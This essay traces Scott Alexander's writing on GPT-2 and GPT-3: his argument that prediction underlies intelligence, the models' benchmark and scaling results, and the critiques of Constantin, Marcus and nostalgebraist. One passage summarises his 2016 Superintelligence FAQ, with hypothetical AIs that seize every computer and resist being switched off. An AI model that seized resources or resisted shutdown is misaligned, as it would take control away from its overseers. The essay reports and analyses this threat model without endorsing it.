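# Scott Alexander on GPT-2 and GPT-3: what he argued, how his view changed, and how it has held up

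## GPT-2, GPT-3 and how Alexander wrote about AI before them

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that assign probabilities to what comes next in a text and can write by repeatedly choosing a continuation. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with the same basic design and more than a hundred times the size. Within days of the GPT-2 announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the model, which had learned only to predict text, was a step toward general intelligence, meaning ability across the range of mental tasks humans can do. When GPT-3 appeared, he asked how much such a program could improve through size alone, and left the question open.

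Alexander is a psychiatrist, not an AI researcher. He wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and later its successor, Astral Codex Ten. By his own account, half of what he knows comes from a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, and the other half from a basic medical education. Early on, he explained to a wide audience the ideas about AI that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been discussing among themselves. More recently, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, a scenario for the next few years of AI. So he is well informed, but he ran no experiments on these models' training, and he has been open about the limits of his technical understanding.

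### How predicting text becomes writing it

In a February 2019 post on Slate Star Codex, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, Alexander used the unfinished phrase "I have a little" to show what a prediction looks like. Several words could follow, and some are much more likely than others. Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that a language model gives "sister" a probability of 30%, "problem" 20% and "secret" 5%, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the rest of its vocabulary. If the program picks "problem", the model calculates new probabilities for the word after "I have a little problem", perhaps 40% for "with", 10% for "and" and 5% for "here". The program picks again, and repeating this several hundred times produces an essay.

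Language models such as GPT-2 work with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2 chooses each token from a fixed list of 50,257, based on up to 1,024 preceding tokens, or very roughly 700 to 800 words of English. This longer context distinguishes it from older text generators that guessed from the last word or two.

Training uses the same step. The program takes a passage that somebody wrote, assigns probabilities to the next token, and compares them with the token that actually came next. It then changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that it would have given the actual token a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

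It may seem odd that a program for guessing should also be a program for writing. The link is a piece of elementary probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each one given everything before it:

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

In the example, the model gives "problem with" a probability of 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%, as a continuation of "I have a little". The probability of any existing text can be calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. The same model can write new text by using these probabilities to choose a token, appending it and repeating. In Alexander's words, "any predictive network doubles as a generative network". One rule for choosing is to take the most likely token every time, which in the example would have given "sister". Another is to draw at random among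 the likely tokens, which tends to produce less repetitive prose.

### What OpenAI built and how well it did

Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in the OpenAI paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They trained four models, ranging from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters. They named the largest GPT-2, and it was about ten times as big as OpenAI's first GPT of 2018. They wanted to train on pages that some human had found worth reading, but checking the web by hand would have cost far too much. So they collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. After they removed duplicates, they had a little over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 113 times as many as GPT-2.

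Radford and colleagues reasoned that a text predictor could learn to translate or answer questions because ordinary web pages are full of accidental demonstrations of such tasks. A news story, for example, might quote a politician in French and then give the English after the phrase "which translates as". A program that predicts the words after that phrase well has, in effect, learned a little translation. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would pick up many such tasks because doing them improves its predictions. A user could then call up a task by writing the kind of text in which it naturally occurs.

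They tested this without any further training. To get a summary they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. To get a translation they wrote out a few pairs of sentences joined by equals signs and left the last pair half finished. Researchers now call that second method few-shot learning, and it became central to GPT-3. The scores were these:

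| Task | GPT-2 | Best systems of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (F1, which measures overlap with the right answer) | 55 | close to the human score of 89 |
| French to English (BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation) | 11.5 | 33.5, among systems that learn without paired translations |
| Factual questions, exact answer | 4.1% | 30–50% |
| Summarizing news (average ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary) | 21.4 | 32.8 |

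These results are poor, and the researchers called GPT-2's performance on such tasks "still far from use-able". Its summaries barely beat three random sentences from the article, which scored 21.0. It scored 5 BLEU translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. The researchers noticed that GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with any name it could find in the passage, so even its reading score, the best of these results, somewhat overstates its ability.

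Still, other details in the same paper made people pay attention. On the reading test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without seeing any example questions, while each of those systems had learned from more than 127,000. The French result surprised the researchers because they had deliberately filtered out non-English pages. When they checked, they found about 10 megabytes of French in the data, about 1/500 of what earlier work on translation without paired texts typically used. Removing "TL;DR:" cut the summary score by 6.4 points, so the plain-language cue was changing what the program did. On factual questions, the smallest model got no more than 1% right, and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly.

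Memorization explains only a little of GPT-2's results on these tests. The researchers searched for overlap between the training text and the tests, and estimated that it raised the reading test score by between half a point and one point. On predicting text, the task it was trained for, GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight standard datasets. Anyone arguing in February 2019 that GPT-2 mattered for general intelligence therefore had to rely on the breadth of the tasks and the improvement with size, rather than on the scores themselves.

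### The machine Alexander had been writing about

Three years earlier, in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Alexander had described a very different kind of AI. The FAQ, loosely adapted from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, introduces general readers to the idea of a mind far more intelligent than any human, and to the reasons for fearing one. Its main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten Lee Sedol, a Go champion with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Six months earlier, in September 2015, no computer had beaten a professional in a fair game. Alexander used this rapid progress to argue that AI might pass through the range of human ability quickly, leaving little time to prepare.

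In the FAQ, the danger comes from the goals a superintelligence is given. Alexander imagines one told to cure cancer that considers only how much cancer it removes, how quickly and with what certainty. Launching every nuclear missile would score well on all three. His second example is a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year. It could calculate a trillion digits on its own hardware, 200 trillion if it seized a supercomputer 200 times as fast, and even more if it seized every computer in the world. It would also resist being switched off, because it couldn't calculate any digits while off. Alexander draws on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and gain power.

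Alexander agrees that a very intelligent machine would know that nobody meant this, but he argues that knowing it would not make the machine care. Humans understand that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. This argument is the strongest part of the FAQ, and it doesn't depend on how the machine is built. Other parts do depend on that, and they fit a machine whose programmers write in its purposes by hand better than one that picks up ordinary usage from millions of web pages. When he explains why a rule such as "cure cancer without killing any humans" would fail, he describes a computer that follows instructions exactly as written and has trouble with what a phrase ordinarily means. He also considers it a major obstacle that someone would have to turn human values into formal mathematics before a program could use them.

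Alexander did not mention language models in the 2016 text; the references to GPT-4 in current copies are editor's notes added years later. He treated language mainly as a weakness of computers (he wrote that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test) or as something a superintelligence might one day use to manipulate people. He was not alone in giving language no special place. Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI scientists the same year, and Alexander later recounted in *Through a Glass Darkly* that her list included writing high school essays alongside folding laundry and beating humans at Angry Birds.

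One argument in the FAQ, about size, anticipates the GPT posts. Alexander asks what would happen if someone moved a human-level AI from hardware like AlphaGo's to the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight, which is about 200 times as powerful. He says the answer depends on how much extra computing power increases intelligence, and he looks to brains for a clue. Larger brains go with greater intelligence, both between species and between people. The step from chimpanzees to humans took only about five million years and, by his account, very minor changes in brain structure. He concludes that once certain key insights were in place, evolution increased intelligence mostly by adding computing power. This is close to what people later called the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent given enough size, data and computing power. But in 2016 he applied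 the idea to a machine that was already as intelligent as a person, and did not suggest that researchers might reach that level by enlarging something simple.

### The predictions of February 2018

A year before GPT-2, Alexander published a long list of forecasts in the Slate Star Codex post *Five More Years* (2018), to be marked on February 15, 2023. Seven of the numbered items concern AI:

- Ordinary people can order a ride in a self-driving car in one or more US cities: 80%
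- The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities: 30%
- Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers: 10%
- An average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000: 30%
- AI beats a top human player at the video game StarCraft: 70%
- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, still exists: 80%
- AI risk as a field feels more widely accepted than in 2018, about the same, or less: 50%, 40% and 10%

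Four of the seven predictions are about vehicles and a fifth is about a game. None mentions language models or any ability with language. Alexander came closest in the paragraph above the list, where he predicted spectacular achievements that nobody would admit meant anything. If translation became excellent, people would call language a formal system that a computer could crack by brute force. If AI could produce images "and even stories to a prompt", everyone would agree that this had nothing to do with real art. He gave no probability for either ability, and he was forecasting how people would react rather than what machines would do. Elsewhere in the post, he put an 80% chance on completely missing the most important trend of the five years. That trend was arguably language models, though it could also have been the pandemic.

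Alexander had given himself a 90% chance of returning to grade his 2018 predictions, and he did so in February 2023. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who was competing with him, judged their own record a bit worse than his in *5 Year Predictions* (2023). In a comment on the AI section, preserved in *GPT-2*, a page in an online archive of his blog, Alexander remarked that 2018 was before GPT-2, which he called the first decent language model, "so even including this category was pretty bold." A numerical forecast about machines that write would have been bold, but calling the mere inclusion of AI bold seems generous, since AlphaGo had been world news two years before the predictions and he had written an FAQ about superintelligence.

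By then his attention had moved to whether GPT-4 would run out of text to learn from and whether companies would keep paying for larger models. He discussed both in his new forecasts for 2028, parts of which survive on *GPT-4*, another page of the archive. He put GPT-4's training cost at $100 million and expected growth in size to keep producing gains, though with less confidence than over the previous five years. He gave a 15% chance that AI would directly cause a visible bump or dip in some big economic indicator.

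Alexander had forecast that everyone would dismiss stories written by AI to a prompt. Such stories arrived only a year later. In February 2019, GPT-2 took one sentence about Legolas and Gimli and continued it into a muddled but recognizable battle in Middle-earth. His forecast about the reaction failed just as quickly, and he was the first person not to dismiss the result.

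## The 2019 argument: prediction as the basis of thought

Alexander made his case in two posts on consecutive days in February 2019. In the first, about hobbits and dreams, he compared GPT-2 with the brain. In the second, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, he replied to a machine learning researcher who had read the comparison and still considered GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher". He didn't lay the argument out formally in either post, but it goes roughly like this:

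1. The brain constantly predicts what its senses will pick up next, and builds a model of the world in order to predict well. Someone who hears chirping and has the concept of a bird can predict that a winged animal is nearby, and that the noise will stop if an arrow hits it.
2. GPT-2 also predicts, but its input is text. It guesses the next word much as a person fills in the last word of "Luke, I am your".
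3. Text is about the world, so a program that gets good at predicting text has to pick up something about the world along the way.
4. People also write by blending what they have read and lived through. They blend it more finely than GPT-2 does, but they aren't doing a different thing.
5. GPT-2 has small skills that nobody taught it, such as counting from one to five or matching a phrase to its acronym. It has them because they help it predict.
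6. Reason and understanding are skills too, so a better predictor could acquire them in the same way.

Neuroscientists call the theory in step 1 predictive processing. Alexander accepted that prediction isn't all the brain does, but he thought it was a very general method.

Alexander illustrates step 4 with a series of plagiarists. A careless one copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word. A more careful one swaps a few words, and a still more careful one rebuilds the sentence. The most careful one keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 wrote fantasy battles by distilling the many in its training data, and that human fantasy writers do the same with those they have read. He thought even Tolkien was blending, but with far more material and far more finely.

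This is a good reply to the researcher, but it proves less than it seems to. *Against LLM Reductionism*, which discusses the exchange, points out that people mean different things when they call something "just" pattern matching. Alexander uses the term so broadly that it covers Einstein, whom he calls a very good pattern-recognizer. A term that broad is neither an objection to GPT-2 nor a point in its favor, because it applies to everything that learns from experience.

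Alexander's most extreme example has the same problem. He imagines giving a text predictor with almost unlimited data and computing power a prompt asking for a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous unproved conjecture in computer science. He argues that the simplest way to predict the next line of any proof is to have a model with the same structure as mathematics itself, so such a program could predict its way to a proof nobody had written. It would still be a pattern-matcher, but he concludes that pattern-matching at that level is what intelligence is. He seems to be right that predicting text does not in itself limit what a system can do. But the example assumes almost unlimited resources, and that training would find the simplest model rather than a clumsier one that works nearly as well. Experiments would have to show whether a real program trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages is heading in that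 direction.

Alexander said he was trying to "play down humans" rather than play up GPT-2. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI were also thinking about general intelligence, but they didn't reason from the brain. They described the AI systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and wanted to build something more general.

### Why GPT-2's stories read like dreams

The comparison with dreams came from GPT-2's story about Legolas and Gimli. Alexander admired how much of the broad outline the program got right. It placed the scene in Middle-earth, brought in Aragorn and Gandalf, and gave the heroes speeches after the victory. The details were inconsistent. Gimli was in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it, and the number of magic rings kept changing.

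To explain this, Alexander turned to the neuroscientists Hobson, Hong and Friston. On their account, the brain runs the same predictive model day and night, but the senses correct its errors only when we are awake. Similarly, real text corrects GPT-2's guesses during training, but nothing corrects them when it writes.

That still doesn't explain why uncorrected prediction should produce dream logic in particular. As Alexander noted, a high school math teacher who is somehow also Aragorn is a terrible prediction. In the Slate Star Codex post he offered three explanations:

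- **Dreams simplify the brain's model.** Hobson, Hong and Friston suggest that the model grows more complicated all day as it learns, and that the brain trims it at night without worrying about accuracy. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand this at all. A model in which the world is a uniform gray void would be very simple, and its only flaw would be that it doesn't match the data.
- **Some learning systems need to dream.** Machine learning researchers told him about Boltzmann machines and the wake-sleep algorithm, older neural network methods in which the network has to generate made-up data as part of learning. He didn't entirely understand these either.
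- **Weak predictors sound like this.** Keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest part of predicting a story, and so the first thing to go when the machine isn't good enough. A sleeping brain might be running at 5% of its capacity, which might be about as good as the best AI of 2019.

Only the last of these explanations fits GPT-2. GPT-2 isn't simplifying anything when it writes, since its parameters stay fixed, and its training has no sleep phase. But the last explanation also depends least on any resemblance to the brain, because any weak storyteller would lose track of the rings, however it worked inside. It can at least be tested. If weakness caused the dreaminess, the dreaminess should have faded as models improved, and it mostly has. Larger models should have kept it if the cause were a lack of outside correction, because they also write from their own earlier output.

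### Does the same task mean the same mechanism?

Alexander wrote that GPT-2 "works the same way as the dreaming brain", but he had shown, at most, that the two do a similar task. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* illustrates the difference with a language model trained only on log files, the records that computer programs print as they run. A person who had to predict the next line might work out what program produced the log and then run it, in their head or on a computer. Another method is to memorize a huge number of logs and fill in the new one by analogy. Both can give good predictions, but the essay suggests that a GPT would probably do something closer to the second.

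Alexander returned to the subject seven years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Kelsey Piper (2026) had argued in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that people were wrong to dismiss current AI as a next-token predictor, because predicting text is only one stage of its training. Alexander thought the dismissal failed even if prediction was the main part of training.

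Alexander distinguishes what shaped a mind from what goes on in it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a math problem isn't thinking about either. Within a lifetime, he says, the brain organizes itself by predicting the next piece of sense data. A child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but still experiences this as adding. Similarly, prediction can shape a language model without making its internal workings a table of which words tend to follow which.

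His example was research at Anthropic on how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires keeping track of how many characters are already on the line. The researchers found that Claude represents this count as a spiral through six internal dimensions. Giving every possible count its own dimension would take 100 dimensions for a 100-character line, and putting them all on one dimension would be too coarse. Claude compares quantities by, in effect, rotating these spirals. So the network had developed a way to count and compare even for a task that is pure next-token prediction.

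I think this defeats the claim that a system trained on prediction can't be doing anything but predicting. But it also weakens the 2019 argument, because if the training task doesn't settle what happens inside, brains and language models could share a training task and still work very differently. Alexander calls the two kinds of prediction a "very close (not exact) analogue" and allows that some of the differences in method might matter. As a human counterpart to Claude's spirals, he offers research on brain cells that track location using doughnut-shaped patterns. That makes both brains and networks look strange, but it doesn't show that they work alike.

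### Constantin's objection and the five-year-old

Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, suggested that GPT-2's mistakes show something other than a lack of power, which is what they would show if GPT-2 did what people do, only less well. The published samples all looked normal to her when she skimmed them, but they stopped making sense when she concentrated. One sample, a science story, describes unicorns named for their distinctive horn and then gives them four horns. Another gives the size of a human brain as one and a half cubic centimeters. In the Middle-earth story, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk.

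Constantin concluded that OpenAI had built something that could pass for human with readers "on autopilot". Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She agreed with Alexander that a lot of human talk is little more than likely words in a likely order, and cited Robin Hanson, who finds that most of his students learn which terms go together rather than how the ideas fit. But she thought machine learning in 2019 could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning.

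Her evidence was informal, and the samples understate how often GPT-2 went wrong because OpenAI had picked them for being good. Still, she identified the real disagreement. Both writers thought GPT-2 resembled a person who isn't concentrating, but they differed on whether concentrating is more of the same process or a different one.

Alexander took this up in a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post replying to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had used lists of GPT's mistakes to argue that such programs have no model of the world. Alexander cited Constantin's point that most adults make GPT-like mistakes, or fail to notice them, unless they focus, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from hers. He argued that careful reasoning is probably not a separate faculty, since people move in and out of it. He thought of a world model as one of the deepest layers of pattern-matching, which appears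 when a network has enough capacity and experience.

He gave several reasons. When one part of the brain dies, another can often take over its work, so the parts may not differ much in structure to begin with. The brain has a fairly consistent area for reading, although people haven't been reading for long enough to evolve one. Abstract reasoning also seems to depend on upbringing. When the Soviet psychologist Luria told an Uzbek peasant that there are no camels in Germany and asked whether a particular German city had any, the peasant answered that a large city should have camels.

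I find the Luria interviews less convincing than Alexander does. When asked what color bears were in a snowy place, a peasant replied that he didn't talk about what he hadn't seen, but would believe an old man who had been there. He was reasoning about whom to trust and refusing to treat the question as a logic exercise.

Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old he knew, who got 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Those figures would fit scores of 11 and 9½ out of 15, so the gap may have been as little as a question and a half. The result is nearly worthless as a measure of how GPT-3 compares with five-year-olds, because nobody can estimate an average from one child, and Marcus had asked the questions to expose GPT's weaknesses, not to find out what children know.

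But one child may be enough for Alexander's point. Marcus's argument depended on the premise that nothing with a world model would make such mistakes. If a normal five-year-old has a world model and makes plenty of them, the premise is false. However, the test can't show that the child and GPT-3 went wrong for the same reasons. Two students can both get 70% on an exam, one through carelessness and the other through memorizing old papers. To tell them apart, an examiner would look at which questions each missed and then change the wording.

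Alexander also wanted to ask sleeping people the questions, since researchers have managed to question people during their dreams. He predicted mediocre scores. Shortly before his wedding, he had dreamed that his bride didn't turn up and that he married one of his friends to avoid disappointing the guests, which made sense to him in the dream. Questioning dreamers would test his 2019 comparison much better than questioning the five-year-old did, especially if the dreamers' mistakes resembled GPT's.

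He wasn't confident in any of this. He put himself "close to 50-50" on whether world models come from deeper pattern-matching. He also suggested that language models might not work like people at all, and that their own method might be powerful anyway, so his expectations for AI no longer depended on the brain comparison being true.

His recent writing continues both lines of argument. In a March 2026 post, quoted on the archive page *Stochastic parrot*, he compares AI's made-up facts to students' guesses in exams, which are an ordinary human habit rather than a sign of a mindless process. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he writes that AI is in a sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. But he also writes that it is confused, doesn't take initiative, has a poor grasp of its situation and tends to hallucinate.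 Machine learning can therefore now do the explicit reasoning that Constantin thought was beyond it in 2019. But today's systems have had a good deal of training besides text prediction, so their success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough.

### Poetry, folk music and chess

Alexander's other claim, that GPT-2 was a general pattern-recognizer whose input and output happened to be text, was easier to test, because anyone who could write a problem as text could give it to GPT-2. Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, began with poetry.

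OpenAI was holding back the full GPT-2, so Branwen used the smallest version. As he describes in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019), he trained it further on 117 megabytes of poems from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. In one variant, he labeled every line with a code for the book it came from so he could ask for a style by giving the code.

Alexander had already tried to get rhyme and meter out of the ordinary GPT-2 and failed. He had assumed that the limit was fundamental, because a program that had never heard a sound couldn't work out rhythm from strings of letters. Branwen's version wrote blank verse in steady iambic pentameter, ten syllables with the stress on every second one. In Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), Alexander said that he had been wrong and that the program had simply lacked training data. This is a small but good piece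 of evidence for his general view, because a limit he had thought fundamental went away with more training. However, the improvement came from specialized training on poems, not from a larger or more general model.

The poems also tended to get worse as they went on. Prompted with Alexander Pope, who wrote in strict rhyming couplets, the program produced one excellent couplet, then lost the rhyme, then the meter, and ended up inventing words or repeating "as well as well as well". When Scott Alexander asked his readers why, one of them, IdleKing, suggested that errors compound. The program predicts each line from the text before it, so a line that is slightly off makes the next one worse. This is only a guess, but it explains the drift in GPT-2's stories at least as well as the theories about sleep do.

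The machine's good lines are hard to judge because readers' impressions of machine poetry depend a lot on what they think they are reading. Alexander included a passage from Tennyson's "Ulysses" among the machine's poems, and admitted that if he hadn't recognized it, he would have skimmed it and assumed it contained several mistakes. At least one reader was fooled. Readers can be too harsh on machine poetry, and presumably too generous as well, since they accept a good deal of nonsense in poetry.

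Branwen next trained GPT-2 on folk music in ABC notation, which writes tunes as ordinary letters and symbols. This let the model learn from the tunes as text and write new ones. Alexander liked the results, though nobody seems to have compared them with any baseline.

Alexander himself suggested chess. Chess players record their games as text, in which "e2e4" means a piece moves from square e2 to e4, and millions of such records exist. A model trained on them learns to predict the next move from the moves so far. To play against it, a person adds their move to the record and lets the model continue. Branwen passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, who had a working version within a week.

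In *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, Alexander (2020) described the match he then played as White. He plays chess about once every few years and was reading the board from a crude text display. Both sides blundered, and he won by checkmate on move 26. The turning point came on move 13, when GPT-2 moved its queen to a5, where Alexander's queen could take it.

A reader called ggreer worked out why. Alexander's opening happened to resemble a standard one, and GPT-2 had been playing the standard replies. In many such games, a black queen on a5 attacks the white king along the diagonal that ends at e1, where the king starts. But Alexander had castled, moving his king away, and then put his queen on e1. GPT-2 made a move that is often good in similar games but was disastrous in this one. Slate Star Codex readers who were stronger players than Alexander had mixed results: ggreer checkmated the program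 in 29 moves, then agreed to a draw in a second game after the hardware cut out.

Two features of the setup made the task harder than ordinary chess. The program received only the list of moves, so it had to reconstruct the position each time, and Branwen thought that including the position in the text would help a lot. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that the program predicted how the game would continue rather than choosing moves to win, so if its opponent played badly, it might predict a game between two bad players and play badly itself.

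Alexander asked how impressed people should be that "the same AI" could write poems, compose music and play chess when nobody had designed it for any of them, and answered that he still didn't know. The question is hard partly because "the same AI" is misleading. The three programs started out identical, but further training had changed each one's parameters differently, and no single program did all three tasks. Branwen and Presser showed that the learning method is general. That is a real discovery, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 had general intelligence.

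OpenAI's original tests are more relevant to that question, despite the poor scores, because in them a single model attempted every task without further training.

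## GPT-3 and the evidence from size

OpenAI repeated those tests on a much larger scale with GPT-3, again using one model for every task without further training. It released the paper in late May 2020, and Alexander responded on June 10 with *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020). He warned readers that he wasn't an expert and that the post would be somewhat incoherent. He wrote that GPT-3 contained no revolutionary advance over GPT-2 but was "just much bigger", and that OpenAI had built it to find out how size affects networks of this kind.

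Alexander offered the post as a summary of questions other people had raised, especially two bloggers he trusted. Gwern Branwen had trained GPT-2 on poems and folk tunes, and nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr account that published text from a GPT-2 trained on his own posts. The two disagreed strongly about what GPT-3 meant, and Alexander said he didn't know enough to settle it.

### How the scores changed with size

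*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described eight models of the same design, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Comparing these models gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, because all eight trained on 300 billion tokens and had the same context length. Besides being larger than GPT-2, GPT-3 had over ten times as much training text and could take in twice as much context.

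The most regular result was on the training task itself. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss fell along a power law:

L(C) = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05 (an invented figure), every tenfold increase in computing would multiply the loss by about 0.89, whether C went from 1 to 10 or from 1 million to 10 million. The loss would keep falling, but each drop of that proportion would take ten times as much computing as the one before. Earlier research had found this pattern in smaller models, and GPT-3 extended it by two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure. One participant in a workshop on these models said the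 pattern "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

Few people want a lower loss for its own sake, though. The dispute was about whether abilities come with it. On three of the tasks that GPT-2 had done badly, GPT-3 did much better:

| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
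|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Factual questions, exact answer | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

The French result partly reflects the training data, because OpenAI had filtered other languages out of GPT-2's training text but left them in GPT-3's. The scores in the last column also depend on the prompt, where the researchers typically put 10 to 100 worked examples. Prompting this way could matter as much as size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a 17-billion-parameter model held the previous record of 68%. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the same series also beat the old record when it had examples, so size doesn't explain all of the improvement.

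Arithmetic showed the sharpest effect of size. The researchers wrote 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exact answers. With worked examples in the prompt, the two largest models scored as follows:

| Problem | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
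| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition or subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition or subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Two operations on three one-digit numbers | under 10% | 21.3% |

GPT-3 probably hadn't memorized the answers. The researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which memorization wouldn't explain.

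The fall in accuracy with longer numbers suggests that GPT-3 hadn't fully learned the general procedure, which is the same for five digits as for three. Part of the trouble may have been the way numbers were split into tokens, which nostalgebraist worked out in *bpe blues +*. The number 3500 becomes 35 and 00, 4500 becomes 4 and 500, and 4761 becomes 4, 76 and 1, which would make adding in columns hard for a person too.

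The jump between the two models may also be less sudden than it looks. Suppose a sum takes five steps, and the answer is right only if every step is. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.5⁵ of the problems, or about 3%. If it improves to 95% per step, it will solve 77%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability on a test that gives no partial credit. The ability is still real, but it is hard to predict from the scores of smaller models.

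On other tasks, size helped much less. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, although the researchers tried several ways of phrasing the task. On the high school part of RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams, it scored 46.8%, against 90% for the best specialized system. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller model scored at chance, and GPT-3 made some progress only on the third of three rounds. No model of any size could reverse the letters of a word. The researchers also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

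### Branwen's case for going bigger

Branwen made the case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3. The results had surprised him because he had thought the previous year's large models showed the curves starting to bend, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. Instead, GPT-3 improved about as much as the earlier curves predicted.

He also suggested why size might produce understanding rather than a bigger store of memorized text. A network can probably memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. On a small amount of text, memorizing is easier, so training finds that solution first. But a large part of the web contains far more sums, in many variations, and memorizing them all would take too much space. At some point, adding becomes the simplest way to predict sums. Few-shot learning could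 arise similarly. If the text contains enough different tasks, a network predicts it better by identifying the current task from the context.

Branwen's account addresses a gap in Alexander's P ≠ NP example, which assumed that training would find the simplest model. Branwen offered it as a suggestion, and nobody had looked inside GPT-3 to check it. The arithmetic scores fit his account, but they would also fit a network with a partial method that failed on long numbers.

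His other argument was about money. By one estimate GPT-3 had cost around $5 million to train, a lot for a machine learning project but very little for a government or a large company. It had used only about twice the estimated computing power of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program in Alexander's FAQ. GPT-3's design dated from 2018, and its training method was about as simple as possible. Branwen thought that models with trillions of parameters were already affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Because crude methods had got this far without the curves bending, he saw every reason to keep building larger models.

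### Nostalgebraist's objections

nostalgebraist (2020) was irritated by the paper. He called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and thought the name misleading. GPT-2 had shown people what happened when someone made a transformer, the network design behind both models, much larger. Since then other groups had reached 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so one more increase taught him little.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that larger models would have more general abilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. Nostalgebraist agreed but found the confirmation unsurprising. Another commenter, dxu, asked him what he would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters before seeing the results. He replied that he would have expected about what happened: better prediction, better scores, and a large remaining gap behind models trained for each specific task.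 His answer is reasonable, but he gave it after the results were known.

His more substantial objection was to the claim that GPT-3 learns from the examples in its prompt. In the arithmetic tests, the researchers gave it 50 solved problems before each question. Anyone who can add needs at most one or two examples to see that the task is addition, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine. If GPT-3 had picked up addition from its training text, the examples only showed it which known task to do. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar system on the spot would be remarkable, but ordinary addition is a bad way to test for that.

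Brown and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that they couldn't tell how far GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt and how far it recognized old ones. But their word puzzles are better evidence of learning than their arithmetic. In one puzzle, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space had been inserted between each pair of letters. It solved 8% of these without examples, 45% with one example, and 67% with 100. Few web pages contain words in that form, so recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Nostalgebraist himself was most impressed by a small demonstration that the paper hardly discussed. Given the definition of an invented verb, "to do a farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

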